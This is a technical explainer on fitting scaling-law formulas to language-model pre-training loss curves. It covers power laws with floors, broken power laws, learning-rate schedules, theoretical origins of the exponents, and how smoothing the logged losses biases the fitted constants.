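# Fitting scaling laws to the loss of a language model during pre-training

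## What is being fitted when a curve is drawn through a training run's loss?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, given the text so far. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. In pre-training, the long first stage of training, an optimisation algorithm goes through billions or trillions of tokens and adjusts the network's parameters to give higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. Engineers log the model's average prediction error, called the loss, throughout the run. The loss falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly, and its record over one run is called the loss trajectory. This decline is regular enough that a formula with three or four constants often fits the trajectory closely. Researchers call such formulas scaling laws.

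Researchers fit scaling laws either to the successive losses of a single run or to the final losses of many runs that differ in model size or in the amount of training text. The formulas look almost the same in both cases, so a constant from one is easy to mistake for its counterpart in the other.

### The loss and its unit

If the model gave probability q to the token that came next, its loss on that token is ln(1/q). The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 2.30 for one tenth, and 0 for a probability of 1. The logged figure, the cross-entropy loss, is the average over many tokens. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. Some papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the loss in nats. A loss of 2.58 nats is a perplexity of 13.2, the value for a model that always spreads its probability evenly over about thirteen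 candidates. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens would have a loss of 11.76 nats, and an untrained network starts near that value.

The loss cannot reach zero because people can continue most sentences in several ways. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) splits the expected loss into the entropy of the language and an excess that is never negative. On a large body of text, no model's loss can fall below the entropy. No one can tell how much of the loss on a single word is entropy without asking people how they would have continued the text. Researchers therefore have to infer the lower limit from how the curve flattens.

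### The measured points

A recent run shows what the raw material looks like. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a model of 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens and released a checkpoint, a saved state of the model, for every 100 steps. They report these losses in nats:

| Tokens (billions) | Held-out loss | Training loss (mean over 2,000 steps) | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
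| 10 | 3.09 | 3.46 | 2,544 |
| 50 | 2.78 | 2.76 | 11,021 |
| 100 | 2.70 | 2.64 | 21,617 |
| 150 | 2.65 | 2.56 | 32,214 |
| 200 | 2.63 | 2.61 | 42,810 |
| 250 | 2.61 | 2.66 | 53,406 |
| 300 | 2.60 | 2.56 | 64,003 |
| 350 | 2.59 | 2.59 | 74,599 |
| 400 | 2.58 | 2.60 | 80,957 |

Training loss is measured on the batch of text the model is currently learning from, so it requires no extra computation and is available for every step. Engineers measure validation loss, or held-out loss, by scoring checkpoints on a fixed set of text kept out of training. Here the held-out column falls in every row, while the training column rises by 0.10 between 150 and 250 billion tokens. Donaghy and colleagues attribute that rise to the changing mixture of web pages, code and mathematics in the batches, and they base all their statements about convergence on the held-out figures.

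Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used smoothed training loss instead. They call it an unbiased estimate of the test loss because their runs used fewer tokens than the corpus contained. Even an unbiased estimate can be of little help late in a run. Over the last 200 billion tokens of OPEN-1B, the held-out loss fell by 0.05, half the size of the drift in the training loss.

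The horizontal axis can show either steps or tokens. A step is one update of the parameters, and the number of tokens consumed is the number of steps times the batch size, as long as the batch size stays the same. In OPEN-1B, the batch size rose from 3.1 million tokens to 4.7 million at the 4-billion-token mark, and to 9.4 million at 360 billion. The stretch from 300 to 350 billion tokens took 10,596 steps and the final 50 billion took 6,358, so the same losses plotted against steps would seem to fall faster at the end. Formulas in this report use tokens, D, unless otherwise noted.

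### The learning-rate schedule

The learning rate scales the size of each update, and the schedule is the plan for changing it over the run. Nearly all schedules begin with a warmup, a short linear climb to a peak. In the cosine schedule the rate then follows half a cosine wave downwards:

η(t) = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)·(1 + cos(π·(t − T_w)/(T − T_w)))

Here T_w is the end of the warmup, T is the end of the run, and η_min is typically a tenth of η_max. OPEN-1B's learning rate rose to 4.5·10^(−4) over 667 warmup steps and fell to 4.5·10^(−5) at 400 billion tokens.

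The warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule holds the learning rate at its peak for most of the run and lowers it only in the last 10 to 20% of steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the emerging standard for pre-training. An engineer using WSD can put off choosing when the run ends, whereas the cosine formula includes T from the first step after warmup.

When *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) compared the WSD and cosine schedules on a model of 210 million parameters, the WSD run's loss dropped sharply once the learning rate began to decay, and ended almost exactly level with the cosine run's. To explain such a drop, Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, compare the parameters to an object moving down a slide while swinging from wall to wall, and suggest that smaller updates let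 the swinging die down. Their formula includes the schedule explicitly.

### The power law with a floor

The basic formula for a loss that flattens out is

L(D) = E + A·D^(−α)

E is the floor, the value the curve approaches with unlimited training. The rest, L − E, is the excess loss. A is the excess loss at D = 1, so its value depends on whether D counts tokens or billions of tokens. The exponent α sets how fast the excess shrinks.

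Take an imaginary run with L(D) = 2.0 + 1.0·D^(−0.3), where D is in billions of tokens:

| D (billions) | Loss | Excess loss | log₁₀ of excess loss | log₁₀ of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.477 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.398 |
| 100 | 2.25 | 0.25 | −0.60 | 0.352 |
| 1,000 | 2.13 | 0.13 | −0.90 | 0.328 |

Multiplying the tokens by ten halves the excess loss, because 10^(−0.3) is almost exactly one half. Taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log A − α·log D, which is a straight line in log D with slope −0.3, and the fourth column falls by 0.30 per row. The last column falls by 0.079, then 0.046, then 0.025, so on logarithmic axes the loss itself curves and only the excess loss is straight. Plotting the excess loss requires a value for E, and a wrong value makes the line curve.

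The same arithmetic explains why published exponents can look very different. Donaghy and colleagues fitted a power law with no floor to their held-out loss beyond the first 5 billion tokens and got 3.44·D^(−0.050). That exponent is much smaller than 0.3, but it is close to the slope of the total loss in the imaginary run, which is 0.046 between 10 and 100 billion tokens. Their formula gives 3.07 at 10 billion tokens, 2.83 at 50 billion and 2.55 at 400 billion, against measured losses of 3.09, 2.78 and 2.58. The measured curve is above the fit at both ends and below it in between, which is the pattern a missing floor would produce. However, the learning rate was changing throughout, and they report that they could not identify a floor over this range.

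### One run or many

The best-known law of final losses is the Chinchilla form, which takes its name from the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built on the strength of it. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters. E is now the entropy of natural text, A/N^α is the extra loss of a perfectly trained model with only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from stopping after D tokens. The exponent on tokens, α in the single-run formula, is by convention β here. They reported E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure and found that these constants fit them poorly, partly because of rounding and partly because the original optimiser had stopped too early.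 Their own values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37.

With N set to one billion and D counted in billions of tokens, the corrected law becomes roughly 2.17 + 1.06·D^(−0.37), which is close to the imaginary run above. Because N does not change during a run, the model-size term is a constant that adds to the floor. The floor of a single run is therefore higher than the entropy of text, in this case by about 0.36 nats, and a bigger model would have a lower one. An E fitted to one run includes the limits of that particular network, so it overestimates the irreducible loss of language.

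The two kinds of fit also require different amounts of compute. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues, 2024) trained 528 models on six datasets, each with its own complete cosine schedule, and kept one final loss from each. Few groups have the compute to do that. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that most of those that state the number of points behind each fit used fewer than 50. OPEN-1B has about 800 checkpoints, but each continues training from the one before, so together they carry much less independent information than 800 runs would, and none about the effect of N.

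### A checkpoint is not a finished run

Under a cosine schedule, the checkpoint at 200 billion tokens cannot stand in for a model trained on 200 billion tokens. OPEN-1B's learning rate there was still about 2.5·10^(−4), 55% of the peak. A run planned to end at that point would have lowered its learning rate to 10% of the peak, and would presumably have finished with a loss below the 2.63 in the table. Xu (2026), in *Survey of Optimizers*, calls this the "hidden endpoint" of cosine decay: every point on the curve depends on a stopping time that may be far ahead.

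Hoffmann and colleagues made the same point about an earlier study by Kaplan and colleagues, who had used one schedule length for all their models. They argue that losses from the middle of a 130-billion-token schedule are higher than a shorter run would reach with its own schedule. This makes short training look worse than it is, and it helped lead Kaplan and colleagues to conclude that extra compute should go mostly into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues' own runs support their argument. They trained each model size with four different schedule lengths, smoothed the training curves, and picked the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. Every one of these points came from the last 15% of a run. In a separate test, they set the cosine schedule to end later than training did, and the final loss was clearly worse when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run.

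In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) compared complete runs of 20 and 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same counts from a 160-billion-token run. They measured accuracy on multiple-choice and similar tasks, not loss. The complete runs scored 46.43% at 20 billion tokens and 49.38% at 40 billion, while the checkpoints scored 46.07% and 49.06%. The gap is small but consistent, about a tenth of the gain from doubling the tokens. After fine-tuning, it was much wider on some mathematics problems. On the easiest level, with sixteen attempts, the model from the complete 40-billion-token run scored 17.96% and the one from the matching checkpoint scored 9.38%.

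The opposite mistake is also possible. Part of the improvement late in a cosine run comes from the falling learning rate, and *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* warns against extending such a curve past its end, where the rate is too low for much further progress. WSD can avoid both problems. Engineers can keep one long run at the peak rate, branch off at any checkpoint, and let the learning rate decay on the branch. Each branch produces a finished model using a fraction of the compute a new run would need.

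Tissue and colleagues point out that every step of a constant schedule can count as its endpoint, so the constant phase alone gives a cleaner curve. That curve still lies above the losses of decayed models. This gap may hardly matter in *diffusion* language models, which produce text by removing noise. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that decay only shifted the final loss by a constant factor, in runs of up to 10 billion parameters, and fitted its laws without any decay. For the largest runs, it extrapolated the undecayed losses over the final 20% of steps. If ordinary language models behaved the same way, a constant-rate curve would have the right shape but overestimate the loss of decayed models.

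### What people want from the fits

Most people who fit a curve to the loss want to predict what it will be at the end of this run or a larger one. A close fit does not guarantee a good prediction. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla form describes the Chinchilla data well when fitted to all of it, but that its predictions for held-out runs worsened as the gap in compute between those runs and the fitted ones grew.

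Others fit curves to compare architectures or hyperparameters, which Li and colleagues list among the choices that scaling laws inform. A fitted curve lets an engineer compare two designs over a range of training lengths. The comparison works only if the learning rates match. Otherwise, one design may seem better only because its learning rate started to decay earlier.

A smaller group of researchers wants to understand how models learn, and in particular why the average loss over millions of very different tokens follows a power law. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) traces the smooth curve to individual tokens that models learn in steps, at widely scattered times, and tests the idea on more than 110 runs.

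## Which formulas describe loss as a function of training tokens?

The simplest formulas for a loss trajectory have one variable, the number of training tokens D. Model size, data mixture and learning rate affect only the constants, so each fit describes one run. Replacing D with the step count doesn't change the exponents if the batch size is constant.

| Form | Formula for L(D) | Constants | Loss at D = 0 | Loss with unlimited D |
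|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure power law | A·D^(−α) | 2 | infinite | 0 |
| Power law with a floor | E + A·D^(−α) | 3 | infinite | E |
| Shifted power law | E + A·(D + D₀)^(−α) | 4 | E + A·D₀^(−α) | E |
| Inverse square root | E + A/√(D + D₀) | 3 | E + A/√D₀ | E |
| Reciprocal | a₀/(1 + a₁D) + a₂ | 3 | a₀ + a₂ | a₂ |
| Broken power law, one break | E + A·D^(−c₀)·(1 + (D/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) | 6 | infinite | E |

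### Power laws, floors and offsets

In the pure power law, A is the loss at D = 1, and the curve is a straight line with slope −α on logarithmic axes. The predicted loss keeps falling towards zero as D grows. The law that Donaghy and colleagues fitted to OPEN-1B, for example, predicts a loss of 2.0 nats at about 51 trillion tokens and lower losses beyond that.

Adding the floor E makes predictions much more accurate. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) compared how well several formulas extrapolate the loss of five language models to larger training sets. The pure power law had a typical error of 0.6 to 1.7% of the loss, and adding a floor made the error roughly ten to twenty times smaller. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) also chose a power law with a floor for validation losses measured at a constant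 learning rate.

If A and α are positive, a power law with a floor always falls as D increases, and it falls more and more slowly. It therefore cannot describe a loss that rises, or one that falls slowly at first and then faster.

The shifted form replaces D with D + D₀. If D₀ is positive, the loss stays near its starting value while D is much smaller than D₀. When D is much larger than D₀, the loss follows an ordinary power law with a floor. On logarithmic axes, the curve is flat, then falls, then levels off again, but on linear axes, its descent slows throughout.

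The offset can also account for a learning-rate warmup, and may then be negative. A linear warmup over W tokens gives the same summed learning rate as W/2 tokens at the peak rate. If progress depends on that sum, the run is W/2 tokens behind one that starts at the peak rate, and D₀ = −W/2. OPEN-1B's warmup took about 2 billion tokens, which would make the offset −1 billion. In the imaginary run from the previous section, L(D) = 2.0 + 1.0·D^(−0.3), this offset changes the loss by 0.016 nats at 10 billion tokens but by less than 0.001 at 100 billion, so late checkpoints contain almost no information about D₀.

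Defazio (2026), in *ScheduleFree+*, fixes the exponent at 1/2 and fits a/√(t + b) + c, where t is the step, b accounts for warmup and c approximates the lowest achievable loss, or floor. Fixing the exponent makes the fit more stable because many combinations of exponent and floor produce nearly the same curve over a limited range. But if the exponent is wrong, the fitted floor will be wrong as well. For example, an inverse-square-root curve with b = 0 that passes through the imaginary run's losses at 10 and 100 billion tokens has a floor of 2.14, while the run's true floor is 2.0. The curve stays within 0.014 nats of the true one between those two points, but it is 0.046 nats too high at a trillion tokens.

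### The reciprocal and logarithmic baselines

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Scaling Law for Large Language Models*, used two other forms as baselines for their own law. In the reciprocal form, a₂ is the floor, a₀ is the total fall from the start to the floor, and 1/a₁ is the number of tokens after which half of that fall is complete. This is a shifted power law with an exponent of 1. Late in the run, ten times as many tokens reduce the excess loss to a tenth, but only halve it in the imaginary run. A reciprocal curve that matches the early losses will usually flatten too soon.

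Their logarithmic baseline is L = log(a₁ + a₂D) + a₃. As printed, it falls only if a₂ is negative, and then faster and faster until it reaches minus infinity at a finite D. Real loss curves fall more and more slowly, so the failure of this baseline isn't evidence against logarithmic curves in general. The more natural version, L = a − b·ln D, also slows down, but it falls by the same amount for every tenfold increase in tokens and has no floor. In the imaginary run, by contrast, successive tenfold increases reduce the loss by 0.50, 0.25 and 0.125.

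### The broken power law

Caballero and colleagues wanted a formula that could also describe sudden improvements and temporary setbacks. They borrowed one from astrophysics that joins several power laws smoothly:

L(D) = E + A·D^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ (1 + (D/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ), for i = 1 to n

E is the loss the curve approaches as D grows, A scales the excess loss above E, and c₀ is the exponent of the first segment. Each of the n breaks has three constants: dᵢ is the token count where it occurs, cᵢ is the change in the exponent, and fᵢ is the width of the transition. Well before d₁, the first bracket is close to 1 and has almost no effect. Well after d₁, it is close to (D/d₁)^(1/f₁), and raising that to the power −c₁f₁ gives (D/d₁)^(−c₁). The exponent of the excess loss is then c₀ + c₁, which doesn't depend on f₁.

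A positive c₁ makes the descent steeper and a negative one makes it shallower. If c₀ + c₁ is below zero, the loss rises after the break. With two breaks, the formula can describe double descent, in which performance gets worse before improving again.

This flexibility requires 3 + 3n constants. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that, with enough segments, the formula can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit alone is weak evidence for it. Extrapolation is a better test. On four of the five language models, the broken form had errors 14 to 42% lower than the power law with a floor, but on the fifth its error was higher. Adding the floor to the power law had made a much bigger difference to the error.

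The formula also cannot predict a sharp break from data that ends well before the break. In an experiment on four-digit addition, the slope changed at about 415 training examples, and accurate extrapolation required data from training sets of at least 720 examples. Even in a noiseless simulation, the data had to extend to about 415 examples.

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* also covers a related but more restricted formula by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, (L − E)/(L₀ − L)^a = b·D^c, where L₀ is the loss from random guessing. This formula can produce an S-shaped descent. As *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes, it defines D as a function of L, so each loss can occur at only one token count, which rules out double descent.

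*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) models loss as a constant floor plus two power laws, a + b·C^(−c) + e·C^(−f), where C is compute, which is proportional to tokens for a single model. The term with the larger exponent dominates early and the other dominates late. If b and e are positive, the fall in loss can slow down but never speed up.

### How a floor can look like a break

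Many plots show the total loss on logarithmic axes without subtracting a floor. The slope of such a plot at any point is d ln L/d ln D, which equals (D/L)·(dL/dD). For a power law with a floor, dL/dD = −αA·D^(−α−1). Multiplying by D/L gives −αA·D^(−α)/L, and since A·D^(−α) is the excess loss L − E,

local slope = −α·(L − E)/L

The slope is the exponent times the share of the loss that is above the floor. As training continues, that share shrinks and the line flattens. In the imaginary run:

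| D (billions) | Loss | Share above the floor | Local slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 33% | −0.100 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 20% | −0.060 |
| 100 | 2.25 | 11% | −0.033 |
| 1,000 | 2.13 | 6% | −0.018 |

The slope shrinks more than fivefold even though the exponent stays at 0.3. OPEN-1B's held-out losses flatten similarly, with an average slope of −0.066 between 10 and 50 billion tokens and −0.028 between 200 and 400 billion.

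A broken power law can reproduce this bend exactly. Taking A·D^(−α) out of the formula as a factor gives

E + A·D^(−α) = A·D^(−α)·(1 + (D/d)^α), where d = (A/E)^(1/α)

The right-hand side is a broken power law with no floor and one very wide break at d, where c₀ = α, c₁ = −α and f₁ = 1/α. In the imaginary run, the excess loss equals the floor at about 100 million tokens, which is the value of d. Someone who fits a one-break formula and lets the floor go to zero could therefore report a slowdown at that point, even though the curve is a single power law plus a floor.

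Noisy measurements can also lead to the reverse mistake. Two straight lines on logarithmic axes that meet at 10 billion tokens stay within 0.031 nats of the imaginary run between 1 and 100 billion tokens. If a real run followed those two lines, a power law with a floor would fit it just as closely.

How sharply the slope changes can distinguish the two. With α = 0.3, a floor alone cannot change the local slope by more than 0.051 over any tenfold increase in tokens. A larger change over the same increase must have another explanation, such as a real change in learning or in the learning rate. This limit matters for interpreting *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025), in which Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues use the one-break form to measure what they describe as an abrupt early slowdown.

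### Why expect a power law at all?

One explanation starts from the data. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, imagines a learner that memorises. Every example has one feature, such as a word, which determines the correct answer. The learner is right if it has met the feature before and wrong if it has not. If feature k appears with probability θₖ, the expected error after n examples is

Σₖ θₖ·(1 − θₖ)^n

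This is the probability that the next feature is k and none of the first n examples contained it, summed over all features. Suppose the features follow a Zipf distribution, in which the k-th most common has probability proportional to k^(−(1+z)). After n examples, the learner has probably seen the features with probability above 1/n, which are roughly the n^(1/(1+z)) most common ones. The total probability of the rest is proportional to n^(−z/(1+z)), so the error falls as a power law in n with exponent z/(1 + z).

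An exponent of 0.3 requires z = 0.43. The frequencies of single words have z close to 0, which would give an exponent near 0. So if the theory applies to language models, the features must be patterns whose frequencies fall off faster than those of words.

The theory also assumes independent examples, an unlimited supply of features and perfect memory. The learner cannot generalise from one feature to another, and it has no learning rate. Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a picture of deep learning but believes it captures a true reason for the observed laws. With a fixed number of equally common features, the error instead falls exponentially, and with exponentially distributed features it falls as 1/n. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes a model in which nested rules generate the data and the basic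 learning curve is S-shaped.

Optimisation theory gives a power-law upper bound on the loss without assuming anything about word or pattern frequencies. Suppose the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the parameters and its gradients are never longer than G. If training starts at distance R from the best parameters and takes suitable steps, the average of the parameter settings up to step t has an expected excess loss of at most R·G/√t.

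Engineers normally measure the loss of the model's latest weights, not of its averaged weights. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound for the latest weights at a constant learning rate. This bound is larger than the one for averaged weights by a factor of about √(1 + ln t), where t is the number of steps. At 100,000 steps, the factor is about 3.6 and changes the slope of the bound from −0.50 to −0.46.

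Such bounds are worst cases, so the actual loss may fall faster. The theory also assumes a convex loss and plain stochastic gradient descent, but the loss of a language model is not convex, and most engineers use Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. Even so, Schaipp and colleagues found that their bound closely matches the shape of a 210-million-parameter model's loss curves. The exact square-root law has less support. Defazio writes that it does not appear in ordinary training, and finds it only with Schedule-Free learning, a method that evaluates a running average of the parameters.

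Another exponent, 1/3, comes from the softmax function, which turns a network's outputs into probabilities. In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues trained a one-layer student network to copy a teacher network that puts most of its probability on a few options. To match the teacher, the student has to increase the scale β of its outputs. When β is large but still far below its target, the excess loss is proportional to 1/β and the gradient to 1/β². Since β grows at a rate proportional to the gradient, β³ grows in proportion to τ, the learning rate summed over training steps, and the excess loss falls as τ^(−1/3). This does not require a power law in the data, but the argument fails once the student gets close to its target. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) extends the argument to attention,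 the mechanism that weights earlier tokens, and identifies it as the likely bottleneck late in training.

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) fitted curves with an exponent of 1/3 to the Pythia models, a public series with many checkpoints, and report good agreement. They also note that 1/3 lies between the two published Chinchilla exponents for data, 0.28 and 0.37. These results give only modest support for 1/3, because the floor can hide an error in the exponent, as in the inverse-square-root example. Liu and Gore report that fits with free exponents also work well.

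### Where the formulas fail

The loss does not follow a simple power law over the first few billion tokens. The formula for the imaginary OPEN-1B run gives 7.7 nats after the first batch of 3.1 million tokens, but the loss would still be close to its starting value of nearly 12, because a single small warmup step would hardly lower it. Defazio left the first quarter of a 40-billion-token run out of his fit, and Liu and Gore dropped the Chinchilla points with too little training because those points clearly do not fit the law. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* likewise found a power law in a 300-billion-token run only after an initial transient. In Hutter's theory, too, the power law is an approximation that holds only once the learner has probably met the most common feature more than once.

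Learning-rate decay also makes the end of the loss curve hard to fit. In a WSD run, the loss drops suddenly when decay starts, and a power law with a fixed exponent and a floor cannot reproduce the steeper curve. A broken power law can, but its break is the point where the engineer started the decay, which cannot be predicted from earlier checkpoints.

A cosine schedule spreads the learning rate decay over the whole run, so the loss curve shows no visible break. Xiong and colleagues used this schedule to train models of 9.8 and 58 million parameters on 400 billion tokens. A power law with a floor explained only 63 to 77% of the variance in their validation losses. In their own law, which treats each token position separately, the late part of the curve follows half a cosine wave as long as the run. The runs were extremely long for such small models, with about 40,000 tokens per parameter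 for the smaller one, so the schedule probably accounted for an unusually large share of the late improvement. *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026) describes newer laws that avoid the problem by making the loss depend on both the schedule and the amount of training.

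## How are fluctuations in the loss smoothed, and what does smoothing do to the fit?

The formulas in the previous section describe smooth curves, but a logged loss goes up and down from step to step. Some of this movement comes from the text used to measure the loss and some from changes in the model. Many researchers therefore smooth the curve before fitting it. Smoothing makes a plot easier to read and some fits more stable, but it changes the shape of the curve and can make a fit look more certain than it is.

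### Where the fluctuations come from

| Source | What varies | Does a fixed validation set remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Batch sampling | The text in each training batch | Yes |
| Finite validation set | The sample of text chosen for validation | No, but it becomes a nearly constant offset |
| Oscillation at high learning rates | The model's parameters | No |
| Loss spikes | The model's parameters | No |
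| Seed noise | The initial parameters and the order of the data | No |

Every training batch contains different text, and some are harder to predict than others. Scoring each checkpoint on the same validation text removes this noise. It also removes the effect of slow drifts in the data mixture, like the one that raised OPEN-1B's training loss for 100 billion tokens.

The validation set is only a sample, so the measured loss has some sampling error. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) scored models on 160 million held-out tokens and used 100 subsamples to estimate this error, which had a standard deviation of 0.001 to 0.002 nats. Because every checkpoint is scored on the same text, the error is nearly the same each time. It therefore adds little noise to the curve but shifts the whole curve, and the fitted floor,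 up or down.

At a high learning rate, updates overshoot and the parameters keep swinging around a better setting. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) describe this with a simple model in which each step adds random noise in proportion to the learning rate. The noise makes the loss fluctuate and raises its average. If a run's loss is unusually high at one checkpoint, it will probably still be high at the next, so averaging a few neighbouring checkpoints does little to correct it. Their noise model predicted the loss curves of small transformers well, although these were trained on tokenised images, not text.

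Loss spikes are sudden jumps from which a run may or may not recover. Some researchers exclude the worst-affected runs before fitting. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026), for example, drops any run whose loss climbs too steeply over 5% of its steps.

Measuring seed noise requires repeating a run, because smoothing a single run cannot show how far it lies from the average of many. Porian and colleagues trained their smaller models with seven seeds each and found that the differences shrink as the loss falls. For models trained on RefinedWeb, a collection of web pages, they assumed a standard deviation of 0.05 nats at losses above 7 and 0.002 at losses below 3. For OpenWebText2, which consists of pages linked from Reddit, they assumed 0.01 at a loss of 3. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, cite a much larger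 figure of up to 3.5% of the loss, which would be 0.09 nats at a loss of 2.6. That figure is the top of the range in published work, whereas Porian and colleagues' figures are typical values for small models with carefully chosen settings.

### How researchers smooth the curve

**Exponential moving average.** Each new value is a mixture of the previous average and the latest loss:

S_t = β·S_(t−1) + (1 − β)·L_t

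*Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* uses an exponential moving average with β = 0.99 where it has only training losses, because the loss varies widely between single steps. The weight of a measurement halves every 69 steps. If the noise is independent from step to step, this average reduces it as much as a plain mean over 199 steps. The time constant τ, which is also the average age of the measurements, is about 100 steps, or 0.47 billion tokens at the batch size OPEN-1B used for most of its run. Qiu and colleagues instead set the half-life to 1% of the run's total steps.

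An exponential average needs no future data, so engineers can display it while a model trains, but it is sensitive to spikes. With β = 0.99, a spike of 1 nat lasting 20 steps raises the average by 0.18 nats, and the increase then takes 69 steps to halve.

**Moving averages over a window.** A centred window covers equally many steps before and after the current one. Porian and colleagues use a centred window that extends 5% of the current step number in each direction, so it runs from 950 to 1,050 at step 1,000 and from 9,500 to 10,500 at step 10,000. Their software logged the mean loss of every 20 steps, so each logged value was about 10 steps out of date. They shifted the curve back by 10 steps and report that this was quite important for matching the validation loss early in training.

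Mircea and colleagues smooth the loss at step t over a window from step t/1.2 to step t, which grows as training proceeds. At step 12,000, it covers the last 2,000 steps. They introduced this window because noise in the raw batch losses made their broken-power-law fits severely unstable.

**Bins equally spaced in log tokens** are intervals whose start and end token counts differ by a constant factor. The researcher replaces the losses in each bin with their mean. With a factor of 1.2, the stretch from 5 to 400 billion tokens becomes 24 points. Late bins contain more measurements, so their means are less noisy. The bins do not overlap, so batch noise in one does not affect the next. Without even spacing on a log scale, the many late steps would dominate a fit on logarithmic axes. Mircea and colleagues also space their points evenly in log steps, but they pick the points from the smoothed curve.

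A Gaussian filter is a centred average that gives nearby steps more weight. Hoffmann and colleagues applied one with a window of 10 steps in the first of their three methods, before choosing the lowest loss among all runs at each level of compute. Smoothing matters here because the lowest of several noisy values is usually below the true loss. If ten runs had the same true loss and independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats, the lowest value would be about 0.08 nats below the true loss on average. Averaging ten steps would reduce the gap to about 0.02 nats.

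A Savitzky–Golay filter fits a low-degree polynomial to the points in each window and takes the polynomial's value at the centre as the smoothed loss. It follows bends in the loss curve better than a plain average over the same window, but with a quadratic it leaves about one and a half times as much noise.

Researchers who need only a final loss can take the mean or median of the losses at several late checkpoints. Li and colleagues mention a study of translation models by Ghorbani and colleagues that used the median, which a brief spike hardly affects. Choshen and colleagues similarly test each prediction against the losses at several late checkpoints, because the loss at a single checkpoint may be unusually high or low.

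Some studies fit the raw losses without smoothing them. Choshen and colleagues fit their laws to checkpoint losses by least squares. *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training* (2026) uses test losses recorded every 2.5 billion tokens, 20 for each of four model sizes. It fits them by minimizing the Huber loss, which limits the influence of outliers. Xiong and colleagues stabilize their token-position law instead of smoothing the losses. Two of the law's three constants fluctuate late in training, so they freeze both once the constants change by less than 0.0001 per billion tokens.

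Researchers often use smoothed training loss in place of validation loss, but the two agree only if they are measured on the same kind of text. Porian and colleagues held out part of their training data for validation, and their two curves matched to roughly within sampling error. In *Predictable Scale* (2025), the same learning rate and batch size minimized both losses, but the lowest smoothed training loss was 2.279 nats and the lowest validation loss was 2.038. A floor fitted to one curve could therefore be wrong by a similar amount for the other.

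### Averaging losses and averaging weights

Measuring the loss of averaged weights, as in Schedule-Free learning, can also produce a smooth curve, but the curve belongs to a different model.

Suppose a model has one parameter θ and its loss is E + ½hθ², which is lowest at θ = 0. If θ jumps back and forth between a and −a, the loss at every checkpoint is E + ½ha². Averaging these losses still gives E + ½ha², while averaging the weights gives θ = 0 and a loss of E. In Qiu and colleagues' model, too, the oscillation raises the expected loss, and smoothing the loss curve cannot remove that increase.

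Weight averaging has an effect similar to lowering the learning rate, so constants fitted to Defazio's Schedule-Free runs are not comparable with constants fitted to the smoothed losses of an ordinary run.

### How smoothing biases the curve

Suppose a filter replaces the loss at D with a weighted mean of losses at D − u, where u is the distance back along the curve and the weights add up to 1. Over short distances,

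L(D − u) ≈ L(D) − u·L′(D) + ½u²·L″(D)

where L′ is the slope of the curve and L″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Taking the weighted mean of both sides gives

smoothed loss − true loss ≈ −(mean of u)·L′ + ½·(mean of u²)·L″

In an exponential average, the lag u has mean τ, so the main error is −τL′. This error is positive because the loss is falling, so the smoothed curve lies above the true one. At each point, the smoothed loss is roughly the true loss τ tokens earlier.

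In a centred window of width w, the forward and backward distances cancel, so the mean of u is zero. The mean of u² is w²/12, which leaves an error of L″w²/24. This error is also positive, because the loss is falling more slowly over time, but it is usually much smaller.

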